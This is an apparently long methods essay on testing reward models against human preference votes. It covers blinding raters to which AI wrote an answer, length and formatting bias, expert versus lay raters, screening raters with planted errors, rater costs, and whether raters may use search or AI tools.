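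The researchers drew 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks, two of them made up of writing tasks, and collected one answer to each prompt from each version. Three non-experts saw each prompt with the answers labeled "Response A" and "Response B" in random order, and chose A, B or a tie. Their instructions told them to consider factual accuracy, completeness, coherence and several other qualities. The researchers then used the hidden record of which version wrote each answer to work out which version had won.

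Four LLM judges compared the same 150 pairs, seeing each pair once in each order. A version won if the judge preferred it both times, or preferred it once and declared a tie once. If the judge's choice reversed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie.

| | Trained version better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 |
| Person 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 |
| Person 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 |
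| Majority of the three people | 76 | 61 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 38 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88 | 40 | 22 |
| GLM-4.7 | 85 | 40 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93 | 35 | 22 |
| Majority of the four models | 95 | 35 | 20 |

The people declared more ties than the models did, but the two groups otherwise agreed closely. Excluding ties, the trained version won 85% of the pairs by the people's majority vote and 83% by the models'. The ties are hard to compare because a person's tie means that the answers seemed equally good, while a model's tie may only mean that its choice changed with the order of the answers.

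Weng and colleagues call this a diagnostic check, which seems right. The three annotators tended to prefer the trained model's answers, but the researchers did not compare the reward's scores with the votes, so the check does not show whether the reward orders individual pairs as people do. They also recruited the annotators internally. Colleagues may know what result a team hopes for, so hiding the sources works less well if they can recognise the trained model's style.

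### Clues in the text

An answer can reveal its source without naming it. One system may number its references while another puts authors and years in brackets. Refusals and safety warnings often follow a company's standard wording. Openings and closings are also distinctive. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a program to tell chatbots apart, and it was right about half the time when given only the first word or word fragment.

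Given the whole answer, the program identified which of five chatbots wrote it 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a test with four smaller models, telling them to avoid lists, bold type and other formatting lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Shuffling the words of an answer also made little difference, so much of what identifies a model is which words it uses.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify which of eight models wrote an answer as they removed clues step by step. Its accuracy began at 81%. It fell to 72% after they cut the opening and closing words and removed the formatting, and to 67% after they also removed capitals, punctuation and symbols. When another language model paraphrased the whole answer before the same stripping, accuracy was still 56%, compared with 12.5% for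 guessing. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the same method was right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Identifying which system wrote an answer is also harder when conditions change. A method in *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) was right 74% of the time when both the subject matter and the model version differed from those in its training data. In general, software trained on output from a handful of candidate systems can identify the source of a single answer with about 75% to nearly 100% accuracy.

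The newest language models can identify which AI wrote a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a text and asked which AI had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though it rarely named the exact model. The models' explanations cited small habits, such as curly quotation marks in GPT's texts, spaces around dashes in Claude's, and stacked adjectives in Gemini's. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and technical answers may show fewer of these habits. Still, the results help to explain Ansari and colleagues' finding that LLM judges can favour their own answers even with the names removed.

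Human raters are probably worse at this than software, but experience makes a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to say whether articles came from a person or an AI system. The four who rarely or never used such systems for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The five who often used them for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Paraphrasing the articles did not mislead them. One of the five did worse on articles by Claude, which that person had never used, so the skill may depend partly on familiarity with the system.

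Telling AI from human writing is easier than telling two AI systems apart, so these figures do not carry over directly. But the engineers and scientists a team would want as raters may well use one of the systems every day and could recognise its answers. In the example, this matters for the 150 pairs whose answers come from different systems. In the other 150, both answers come from the same model, so recognising it favours neither answer.

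### Asking raters to guess

The simplest test for a leak is to ask raters which system they think wrote each answer. Suppose the answers come from two systems, M and N, and raters identify M's answer correctly in 62 of 100 pairs. A blinding index turns this into a number that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect identification:

index = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

If raters either recognise the source of a pair or guess at random, the index is the share of pairs in which they recognised it. Under that assumption, raters recognised the source in 24 pairs and guessed half of the other 76 correctly, for a total of 62 correct answers.

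The 95% interval for the share of right guesses is

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100)

or about 52% to 72%. It excludes 50%, so the raters did better than chance, though the leak could be anywhere from slight to serious. The calculation assumes 100 independent guesses. If five raters made 20 guesses each, one of them with a good eye could account for most of the result, so the team should also look at each rater separately. A clearly negative index is a warning too, because it means that raters consistently mistake M for N. They would then be applying their expectations to the wrong system.

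Raters should guess who wrote each answer only after they have cast all their votes. Zhu and colleagues asked for the guess first in their unlabelled condition, so their workers may have chosen with a suspected author in mind. *LLM or Human?* (2026) also supports waiting, because it found that people who had to guess whether an AI system had helped to write a research abstract evaluated it differently from people who knew. Those who knew paid more attention to the evidence and to how well the abstract communicated it.

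The index can be above zero even if style has not revealed the source, because raters may believe that M is the better system and guess that it wrote whichever answer they preferred. If they prefer M's answer in 62 of 100 pairs, they will guess right 62 times without recognising M's style. The team can separate the two explanations by looking at the 38 pairs in which raters preferred N's answer. Raters who guess from quality will get nearly all of those wrong, while raters who recognise M's style will get more than half of them right. The team can also ask raters what prompted their guesses. A reason such as "the references are in its usual format" points to a leak, while "it was more accurate" points to a guess from quality.

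If raters recognise the sources, the team can remove the clue they mention, use raters who don't know the systems, or rely more on pairs from a single model. It should report the index in any case.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

Even with perfect blinding, the way an answer looks and sounds could influence raters. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study did not know which answer was meant to be better, but answer length influenced their judgments.

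SurveyLens shows how hard it is to hide which system wrote a long answer. Guo and colleagues suspect that visible structure partly drove their experts' votes on content. One system's surveys were four times as long as human-written ones and another's were less than a tenth as long, so the two were easy to tell apart even with their names hidden. An expert comparing 50 pairs would also have seen each of the 11 systems about nine times. The 1,100 comparisons reportedly took about 14 hours in total, or at most 46 seconds each. Nobody can read two literature surveys in that time, so the experts must have relied heavily on what they could see at a glance.

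One remedy is to estimate the pull of length and subtract it. The team can add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(q + b × d)))

Here q is the difference in quality between the systems that wrote A and B, d is the number of doublings between B's length and A's, and b is the effect of each doubling. The team estimates q and b together from the votes. If b were 0.4, an answer twice as long as an equally good one would win 60% of the time. Further terms can cover headings, lists and bold type.

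This correction works only if length varies somewhat independently of the system. If M's answers are always twice as long as N's, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether raters preferred M or preferred longer answers. The correction may also remove a real difference in quality, since an answer that explains both the plated metal and the resulting risk of a short circuit needs more words than one that explains only the metal. Rewriting answers to change their length, as Yang and colleagues did, gives clearer evidence but takes more work.

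For testing a reward model, breaking down its accuracy by whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter answer may be more useful than a corrected score. If raters preferred the longer answer in 200 of the 300 pairs, a rule that always picks the longer answer would be right 67% of the time. A reward model with 70% accuracy would barely beat that rule, so the team should look at its accuracy on the 100 pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer.

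Confident tone is harder to count than words or headings. The team could measure its effect by writing a confident and a hedged version of some answers, with the same technical content, and giving the two versions to different raters. They could also use the sheet's question about major errors. If raters often choose a fluent answer that they marked as having a major error over one without, they are not following the instructions.

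### Whether to reformat the answers

Putting all answers into one format removes several clues to their source, including differences in citation style. It also reduces the influence of attractive layout, so raters can concentrate on what the answers say. Work by Sun, Modarres and their colleagues suggests that this will hide the source better from a casual reader than from a trained classifier.

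One objection to reformatting answers is that it changes what people are judging. A table of charging limits at different temperatures may be the most useful part of an answer about batteries, and turning it into a paragraph makes the answer worse. Paraphrasing is riskier because the model that does it can introduce an error or correct one. Even stripping symbols automatically can change an answer's meaning, since "−20 °C" becomes a different temperature without its minus sign. Reformatting can also harm only one system's answers, as may have happened to one system's reports in a study using ScholarQA-CS2, a set of computer science questions.

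It is better to change only what doesn't affect whether a technical answer is correct or useful. Researchers can use one font and one citation style and remove greetings and the system's mentions of its own name, but they should leave tables, equations, code and warnings as they are. A script should apply the same rules to both answers, and someone who knows the subject should compare a sample of the edited answers with the originals. Refusals should stay in the study, with the company's name removed, because refusing a reasonable question is part of how the system performs.

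The reward model must then score the text that the raters saw. If the raters read a cleaned answer and the reward model scores the original, a disagreement may come from a greeting or a block of hidden reasoning that no rater saw. Weng and colleagues removed the reasoning before any scoring in their evaluations, so that judges saw only what a user would see. The team can also score the original versions as a separate test. If X reverses its order on 30 of the 300 pairs when only the formatting has changed, then formatting alone determines its preference in one in ten pairs.

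## Choosing raters who know the subject

Blinding stops raters from judging an answer by its maker's reputation, but it doesn't help them spot errors. A rater who can't check the chemistry in an answer about batteries will judge it by its length, fluency and confident tone. The team in the example therefore has to decide how much its raters need to know, based on how advanced the questions are and whose judgment the reward model is meant to stand in for.

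Many studies in which people evaluate computer-generated text don't use domain experts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey of such studies in which only 28% used them.

### What a knowledgeable rater notices

Expertise helps a rater notice false claims, omissions and steps that would not work. Answer B's claim about the frozen liquid is false, but it sounds right to anyone who is thinking of water. Omissions are hard to see because every sentence in an answer may be true, even if it explains the plated lithium without mentioning that it can short-circuit the cell. An answer might also suggest an unworkable step, such as warming a cold battery by charging it at a higher current. This seems sensible because current produces heat, but it would also plate more lithium.

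Martin-Boyle and colleagues give other examples from research papers, such as an answer that misstates what caused what in an experiment or merges two theories because they look alike. They also had ten scientists judge answers about the scientists' own papers. The scientists readily caught wrong and incomplete answers, but even they missed subtle fabrications and citation errors, which a list of error types appeared to help them find.

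### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

The most direct way to measure what expertise adds is to show experts and lay people the same pairs of answers. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, did this in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 requests in each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their own field and explained why. Ten lay people per field, recruited online, compared the same pairs, as did GPT-4 as an LLM judge.

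| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay raters with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

We can use each group's disagreement with GPT-4 to estimate the range of disagreement between the experts and the lay raters. In dietetics, the experts and GPT-4 chose differently 36% of the time, and the lay raters and GPT-4 chose differently 20% of the time. Because there were only two options, the experts and lay raters must have differed on at least 16% of choices (the difference) and at most 56% (the sum). In mental health, the range is 20% to 60%. The two groups therefore disagreed on some choices, but we can't tell from the study whether the gap was modest or very large. Each field had 25 requests, so a single request changes a percentage by four points.

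The experts' explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts brought in facts that appeared in neither answer, while GPT-4 tended to repeat details from the answers. One dietitian objected to a statement about carbohydrates and disease risk because "carbohydrates alone do not increase the risk necessarily". A psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. A lay rater might well find that answer more helpful than the alternative because it gives a definite reply.

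Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay people see what experts see in GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. Some replies endorsed the poster's account, for instance by agreeing that somebody else was to blame. Two raters with clinical training marked where this happened in 60 replies. Lay raters, about three per reply, used a simplified version of the same form. Their majority vote caught 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked (60%) and flagged 14% of the places where both had marked nothing.

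The lay raters missed these instances even though the form asked about them. They also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's account more often. An overall preference from these raters would have hidden that difference in endorsement. This study was about emotional support, and even the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40), so the gap between lay and trained raters may not be the same size in engineering.

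Lay raters may also want something different from an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated AI answers to patient-style questions. The lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, they tended to trust the more accurate answers more. Fifteen people are too few to establish either pattern, but the ChatGPT result is plausible for technical material, because the precise answer about batteries has to mention graphite and plating.

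### A check with deliberately corrupted answers

An older experiment shows what can happen when a team relies on general contractors. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, were collecting pairs of answers to train a reward model and wanted to confirm that people preferred the intended answer in each pair. The questions came from Stack Exchange, whose question-and-answer forums cover subjects from biology to running computer systems. For each question, the researchers had ChatGPT write an answer using web sources, split it into separate claims, change each claim into something false but believable, and recombine the altered claims.

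Raters from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, compared the corrupted answer with three others. GPT-4 made the same comparisons. Each row of the table covers 556 pairs.

| Answer compared with the corrupted one | Raters preferred it | GPT-4 preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's top-voted human answer | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| ChatGPT's answer without web sources | 71.9% | 89.7% |
| ChatGPT's answer with web sources, before corruption | 74.5% | 93.2% |

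The 61.0% depends on style as well as on how well people can spot a false answer. The corrupted answer still read like ChatGPT, and the raters liked ChatGPT's writing. When neither answer was corrupted, they preferred ChatGPT's answer with web sources to the top-voted human one 63% of the time. The bottom row is a fairer test because both answers began as the same text.

A simple model turns that row into a rate of detection. Suppose raters reject the corrupted answer whenever they notice the corruption, which happens in a share d of the pairs, and otherwise choose at random. Then

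0.745 = d + (1 − d)/2

which gives d = 0.49. The raters would have noticed the corruption in about half of the pairs, and the same sum for GPT-4 gives 86%.

Even this estimate measures preference directly and error detection only indirectly. Rosset and colleagues told raters to weigh usefulness, relevance, thoroughness and other qualities along with truth, and didn't let them choose a tie, so a rater could spot a false claim and still choose the answer that contained it. ChatGPT made the changes, so some may have been too slight to matter. No specialists judged these pairs, so the experiment can't show how much better a biologist would have done on the biology questions.

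The experiment shows that ordinary contractors chose a deliberately falsified answer over the original about a quarter of the time. A reward model that always chose the original would have appeared wrong on those pairs. GPT-4's better result is a good reason to check what raters can detect before using their votes as a standard. It doesn't justify replacing people with an LLM judge in general, because a judge can share a reward model's errors and both models in the experiment are long out of date.

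### Knowing the field and knowing the exact question

A degree in the right subject may not be enough. An electrical engineer who designs chargers knows a good deal about batteries but may never have had to think about what happens inside a graphite electrode. On the question about cold charging, that engineer is a near expert, who knows the surrounding field, while someone who studies lithium plating is a deep expert, who knows the topic itself.

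Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that builds tools for scientists, compared the two kinds of rater. They were testing the automatic score in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions for systems that search the literature and write long reports. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produces the score by averaging four measures:

- how many of the points that a good answer needs are in the report
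- how much of the report is relevant to the question
- how many of the citations support the claims they are attached to
- how many of the claims have full support from their citations

This is an LLM judge and not a trained reward model, but the problem of choosing raters to check it is the same.

The researchers hired five raters through the freelance platform Upwork. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree. Four were computer scientists, and one was a mathematician who had rated computer science material before. The reports came from six systems: the institute's own, a small model fine-tuned for the same task, Elicit, OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity and Storm. Raters ranked reports from three of the six systems at a time, so each ranking gave three pairs.

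The raters worked in three settings:

- **Random assignment.** The team handed out 200 questions at random, with two raters for each, and collected verdicts on 600 pairs.
- **Near experts.** The four computer scientists sorted unused questions into those within, near or outside their expertise. Each then judged five questions from the first two groups, with priority for those within it. This produced 60 pairs.
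- **Deep experts.** All five raters wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the answers. This produced 75 pairs.

In the last two settings, the raters also judged the reports on each of the four measures before ranking them, so the whole task took about 90 minutes instead of 45 to 50.

The 55.0% agreement between raters mentioned earlier comes from random assignment, and it treats a tie from one rater and a preference from the other as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues write that giving these cases half credit raises the figure to 82.9%. That can't be quite right, because half credit on the remaining 45% of pairs could raise it to at most 77.5%, so the stricter 55.0% is safer to use. Raters agreed more often when comparing a strong system with a weak one (73.1%) than when comparing the two best (55.3%).

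The automatic score matched the raters' preferences on 51.6% of the randomly assigned pairs. In the other two settings, agreement varied with the raters' expertise:

| Share of pairs on which the automatic score and the rater agreed | Near experts (60 pairs) | Deep experts (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of the rater's four separate judgments | 66.7% | 58.7% |
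| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims with full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The top two rows compare raters with the overall automatic score, and each of the other rows compares raters' judgments of one quality with the automatic measure of that quality. Automatic scoring agreed better with near experts overall, but it agreed better with deep experts on relevance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet reproduce a deep expert's assessment.

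The raters went back over 151 disagreements with the model about whether a passage was relevant, all from the 20 reports on which people and the score had differed most. They saw the model's reasoning, where there was any, and could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Near experts and deep experts each kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near experts switched to the model's answer significantly more often, while deep experts were more inclined to call the difference subjective.

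This may be reasonable, because a near expert can learn from a good explanation of why a passage matters. But the explanation could also be persuasive and wrong, and a near expert is less able to tell than an expert. This is another reason to hide any model's assessment until the raters have voted.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The difference between 65.0% and 57.3% is 7.7 percentage points, and the samples are small. Its 95% margin of error is

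1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/60 + 0.573 × 0.427/75) ≈ 0.165

or 16.5 points. The true difference could be anywhere from 24 points in favour of near experts to 9 points in favour of deep experts. Each setting would have needed about 300 pairs for the margin to shrink to the size of the difference. Even that is optimistic, because these pairs came in threes from the same question and from only four or five people. The significance test on the 151 disagreements has a similar weakness.

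The two settings differed in more than expertise. Near experts judged questions that real users had asked, while deep experts judged questions they had written themselves, which may have been harder. The mathematician took part only in the deep setting. Falcon, another research system, replaced Elicit there because the team couldn't get access to Elicit. That replacement probably doesn't explain why the automatic score agreed less with deep experts. Raters and the score had disagreed persistently about Elicit's reports, and leaving those reports out of the random setting raised agreement from 51.6% to 58.9%, so removing Elicit should have raised agreement with deep experts too.

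Only one person judged each question in the near and deep settings, so we can't tell whether deep experts agree with one another more than near experts do. If they don't, the deep experts' lower agreement with the score may reflect strong personal opinions as much as greater knowledge. The raters did have different priorities. One ranked reports mainly by relevance and coverage, while another cared much more about whether the claims were supported.

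A cleaner study would have at least two near experts and two deep experts judge the same pairs. The team in the example could do this with 60 of its 300 pairs. Until someone does it on a larger scale, the finding is only a plausible hypothesis. Even so, high agreement with a model may not mean that the raters are good, since near experts may agree with the model because both missed the same mistake.

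### Screening raters with planted errors

Most screening tests catch carelessness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, required its online raters to have an approval rate of at least 99% and to have passed the recruitment site's test for AI tasks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. It also asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases where they had called it "much better" and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

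Such checks are useful, but a careful person can pass them all without knowing anything about batteries. Even experts with long experience can disagree. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had experts score product ideas based on patents. All had at least five years of professional experience in the domain, and the technical experts had also published peer-reviewed research. Their agreement on exact scores was often close to chance. On technical validity, it was slightly below chance in language processing and further below in materials chemistry. They agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half, so part of the disagreement arose because some experts marked more strictly than others. Judging a business idea also leaves more room for opinion than checking an explanation.

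A test with planted errors comes closer to measuring the skill the team needs. One expert copies a correct answer and introduces one error, and a second expert confirms that the original is right and the copy is wrong. The errors should include false claims, omissions and unworkable steps, some serious and some subtle. The candidate sees the original and the copy side by side, marks any major error and picks the better answer.

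With 20 such pairs and a pass mark of 15, someone who guesses has a 2% chance of passing, and someone who is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance. A test of ten pairs with a pass mark of eight is less reliable, because it would pass 5% of guessers and fail almost a third of raters who are right 80% of the time.

The team should try the test on known experts before fixing the pass mark. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A rater who noticed 44% of the errors in the 20 pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 14 on average, and would miss a pass mark of 15 about half the time. That pass mark could therefore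 turn away real experts if the planted errors are subtle.

The team should also count how often candidates object to the original answers, since a candidate who marks a major error in every answer will catch all the planted ones.

The test must depend on facts that experts can verify. If the team selects people because they agree with its own preferences, with one another or with an existing reward model, the choice of raters predetermines the study's result. The team can also plant errors in a few pairs in the main task to check whether raters are getting tired. It should exclude those pairs when calculating the accuracy of X or Y.

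### Matching raters to questions

A rater who passes a test on batteries may know little about bridge design, so the instruction sheet lets raters skip questions outside their field. The rating page can show the question alone and ask whether the rater has worked on this topic, knows only the field around it, or is outside the field. The rater must answer before seeing the two responses, because a fluent response can make an unfamiliar subject feel familiar. Hirota and colleagues likewise limited their experts to patents the experts could confidently interpret.

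Declining a question must not cost the rater money. If the team pays per verdict, a rater who admits to not knowing electrochemistry earns less than one who guesses. The team can pay for the time spent reading a declined question, or pay by the hour.

Raters may also decline questions just because they are difficult. In a separate check on citations, Hwang and colleagues let 15 researchers skip claims outside their expertise, but told them to avoid skipping where possible so that the sample would not be skewed towards simple claims. If there are enough raters, it is better to pass a declined pair to someone else and report how many pairs no qualified rater judged. If raters decline one offer in five, the team will have to make about 1,125 offers to get its 900 verdicts.

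"I can't judge this" should be a separate option from "both answers are bad". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a blind comparison that combined them in one button, labelled "Both bad / cannot judge". A vote for that option could mean that the answers were poor or that the rater didn't know enough to judge them, and the team would need to respond differently to each. The raters had at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and they saw a reference answer alongside the two responses, which usefully reduced the knowledge they needed. A reference answer works when a question has a settled answer, but it helps less with open questions, where a good response may take a different approach.

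The software should store the rater's declared level of familiarity alongside each vote. The team can then calculate the accuracy of X and Y separately for deep and near experts. If X does much better with near experts, it may be rewarding answers that look right only to people outside the topic. The team could check by asking deep experts to judge some of the pairs that near experts judged.

Researchers may be tempted to do the rating themselves when they are the nearest available experts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, online raters handled most comparisons, but three of the researchers judged the 100 pairs that tested for vague answers, because those pairs often needed specialist knowledge. Since the researchers also knew the hypothesis, an outside expert would be a safer choice, even if that meant rating fewer pairs.

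### Having experts write the questions

For the deepest questions, it can be easier to choose the experts first. Each expert writes a few questions on a topic they know well and then judges the answers, as Hwang and colleagues' raters did. This guarantees that the raters know the subject, and it adds questions about difficulties an outsider wouldn't know to ask about.

In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), 30 cybersecurity experts wrote 115 open-ended questions on subjects such as network security and the risks of particular computer commands. Experts also chose background documents for the questions. OpenAI's o3, acting as an LLM judge, agreed with the experts' preferences 80% of the time without those documents and more than 90% of the time with them. Documents can apparently give another judge some of what a deep expert knows. They might also help near experts,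 though this result doesn't test that.

Before seeing the responses, question writers should expand the instruction sheet's one line on the correct answer into a full list of what that answer must contain and any mistakes they expect. This makes it harder to adjust the standard later to suit the more attractive answer. A second deep expert should also judge every pair, because the question writer may favour one school of thought and agreement can't be measured from a single verdict.

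Experts may not ask the questions users ask, so the team could keep 200 questions from real users, have experts write the other 100, and report the results for each set separately. If it merged the results, X's accuracy would depend partly on how many hard questions the experts chose to write.

### What the raters cost

Published rates vary enormously. Suppose each of the team's 900 verdicts takes five minutes, for a total of 75 hours.

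| Raters | Hourly rate | Cost of 75 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people recruited online, Szymanski and colleagues | $12 | $900 |
| Contractors, Rosset and colleagues | At least $15 | At least $1,125 |
| Raters with advanced degrees, Hwang and colleagues | $31 | $2,325 |
| Specialists in mathematics and 30 other subjects, Yasunaga and colleagues | $250 | $18,750 |

The rates come from different years and kinds of work, and the highest may partly reflect how hard it was to find specialists in so many subjects. Yasunaga and colleagues describe finding capable experts as a key challenge. Szymanski and colleagues gave each dietitian and psychologist a $75 gift card for a survey of 25 comparisons, or $3 per comparison, including the explanations.

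Reading time can affect the cost of rating more than the hourly rate does. In the near and deep settings of Hwang and colleagues' study, each set of three reports took 90 minutes to rate, so just 135 pairs took about 68 hours and cost roughly $2,100. The small samples aren't surprising given that expense, and a second rater for each question would have doubled both the time and the cost.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest saving money by having LLM judges eliminate the weakest systems first, so that experts compare only the best ones. That makes sense for choosing a chatbot, but in a test of a reward model, another model's errors would determine which pairs people see. A safer way to save money is to use near experts for most pairs and reserve deep experts for a random sample and for pairs on which the near experts disagreed or marked "cannot tell". The random sample is essential because near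 experts can all agree on a wrong answer, and deep experts would not otherwise see those pairs.

### When near experts are the better choice

Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for judging detailed content, but suggest that near experts may be more suitable when an automatic score is meant to predict what general users think. A specialist in lithium plating may mark down an answer for leaving out a mechanism that only other specialists care about. If the assistant's users want to know whether they can charge an electric bicycle in an unheated garage, that rating would push the reward model towards answers that are too technical for them.

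The argument applies to clarity, level of detail and usefulness. It is much weaker for correctness, because a user who can't detect a false statement about charging will still damage the battery by following it. Different people can judge correctness and preference. A deep expert marks major errors in both answers, and near experts who haven't seen those marks choose the answer they would rather receive. If only one answer has a major error, the expert's finding decides the reference label, in line with the instruction sheet. Otherwise, the near experts' preference decides it. The near experts' votes on pairs decided by the expert are still useful, because they show how often readers preferred an answer that would mislead them.

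## Letting raters search, run code or use AI

Even a deep expert sometimes has to look up a constant or a version number, and a near expert will find something to look up in almost every answer. The team in the example therefore has to decide which tools its raters may use. Tools can make labels more accurate, but they take time. Some also show another model's opinion to the raters, who are there because their judgment is independent of models.

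### What a search engine can settle

Search works best when a claim is short and a reliable source has already published the answer. A rater can find out in a minute or two which version of a program introduced a feature, what the melting point of tin is, or whether a cited paper exists. Checking whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for takes longer, because the rater has to read it.

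Search is less useful for checking a derivation. If an answer calculates the voltage across a component in six steps, probably no web page has those steps with those numbers, so the rater has to redo the calculation. Search rarely settles a design trade-off either. Whether a small company should split one large program into several services depends on its staff and traffic, and a rater who searches will find articles strongly in favor of either choice.

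Raters who don't know the right terms can even find support for the wrong answer. Someone who has never heard of lithium plating might check the battery answers by searching for "battery freezing damage". Many of the results would be about car batteries, which contain diluted acid and can freeze when flat. Those pages would seem to confirm answer B's claim about frozen liquid. A rater who instead searched for the metallic lithium mentioned in answer A would soon find the right explanation.

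### Skilled people with web access

The best-known evidence on how much web access helps people outside their field comes from GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

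Random guessing would score 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the others about 12%.

Participants in GPQA answered questions rather than comparing answers, so these figures don't measure how accurate near experts would be as raters. Comparing is easier in some ways, because the two answers supply terms to search for and claims to check, but a fluent wrong answer can mislead a rater. The questions were also designed to be unusually hard to look up. Still, GPQA makes it doubtful that half an hour of searching can turn a clever outsider into an expert.

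Language models have since overtaken both groups. On the hardest 198 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer covers new models because scores are so close to the maximum. The human figures are for all 448 questions, so the comparison is not exact, but a rater with a current model would probably do far better on such questions than one with a search engine. A team would therefore restrict AI help to keep raters independent, and may lose some accuracy by doing so.

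### Which tools studies have allowed

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encouraged raters to search the internet, for instance to check facts, but banned them from using language models. Raters also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues let raters use search engines, leading language models, and models specialised in fields such as mathematics or code. Raters had to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts. For code, they told a language model to run it and verify that it was correct. They remained responsible for the final judgment and could not leave it entirely to a model. To save time, Liu and colleagues had a language model mark many of the answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect beforehand. Each label took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

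The second policy is easier to defend for training data, which Liu and colleagues were mainly producing, because a reward model can learn from an accurate label whatever its source. In a test, the same policy could bring a language model's errors into the labels.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, used two groups of raters to calibrate the automatic judges that score answers from the search assistant of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. One group saw only the question and the answer. The other also saw the scoring system's reasoning and the evidence it cited, which could help them catch subtle false claims. The researchers hid this material from the first group because they expected people to trust the model's reasoning too much. When the groups' scores conflicted, senior experts decided.

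Some teams show raters retrieved passages or a reference answer instead of having them search. This saves time and gives every rater the same material, but whoever chooses the material influences the verdict. If the passages come from the search that one of the two answers was based on, they will tend to support that answer.

### Whether tools improve the labels

Liu and colleagues tested their protocol by having the same raters label three similar batches of pairs under different conditions. They then trained a reward model on each batch and averaged each model's scores on standard benchmarks.

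| What the raters had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for the pair, written by a language model | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

In a preliminary check, models trained on the different batches differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 could be due to which pairs were in the batch. The last gain, of 2.1 points, is harder to explain that way. But raters received all the tools and the detailed protocol together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of search. It also measures label quality only indirectly, through a reward model trained on the labels. At least one of the benchmarks takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings, so a reward model trained on labels made with a language model's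 help might score well there partly because both sets of labels reflect similar preferences.

The team also relabelled its human-verified pairs in several ways. On objective questions, people without language models matched the verified labels 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and the two together 87%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76%, 63% and 77%, so the combination did little better than people alone. The comparison favours the combination, because people had made the verified labels with help from language models.

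### Search and code for AI judges

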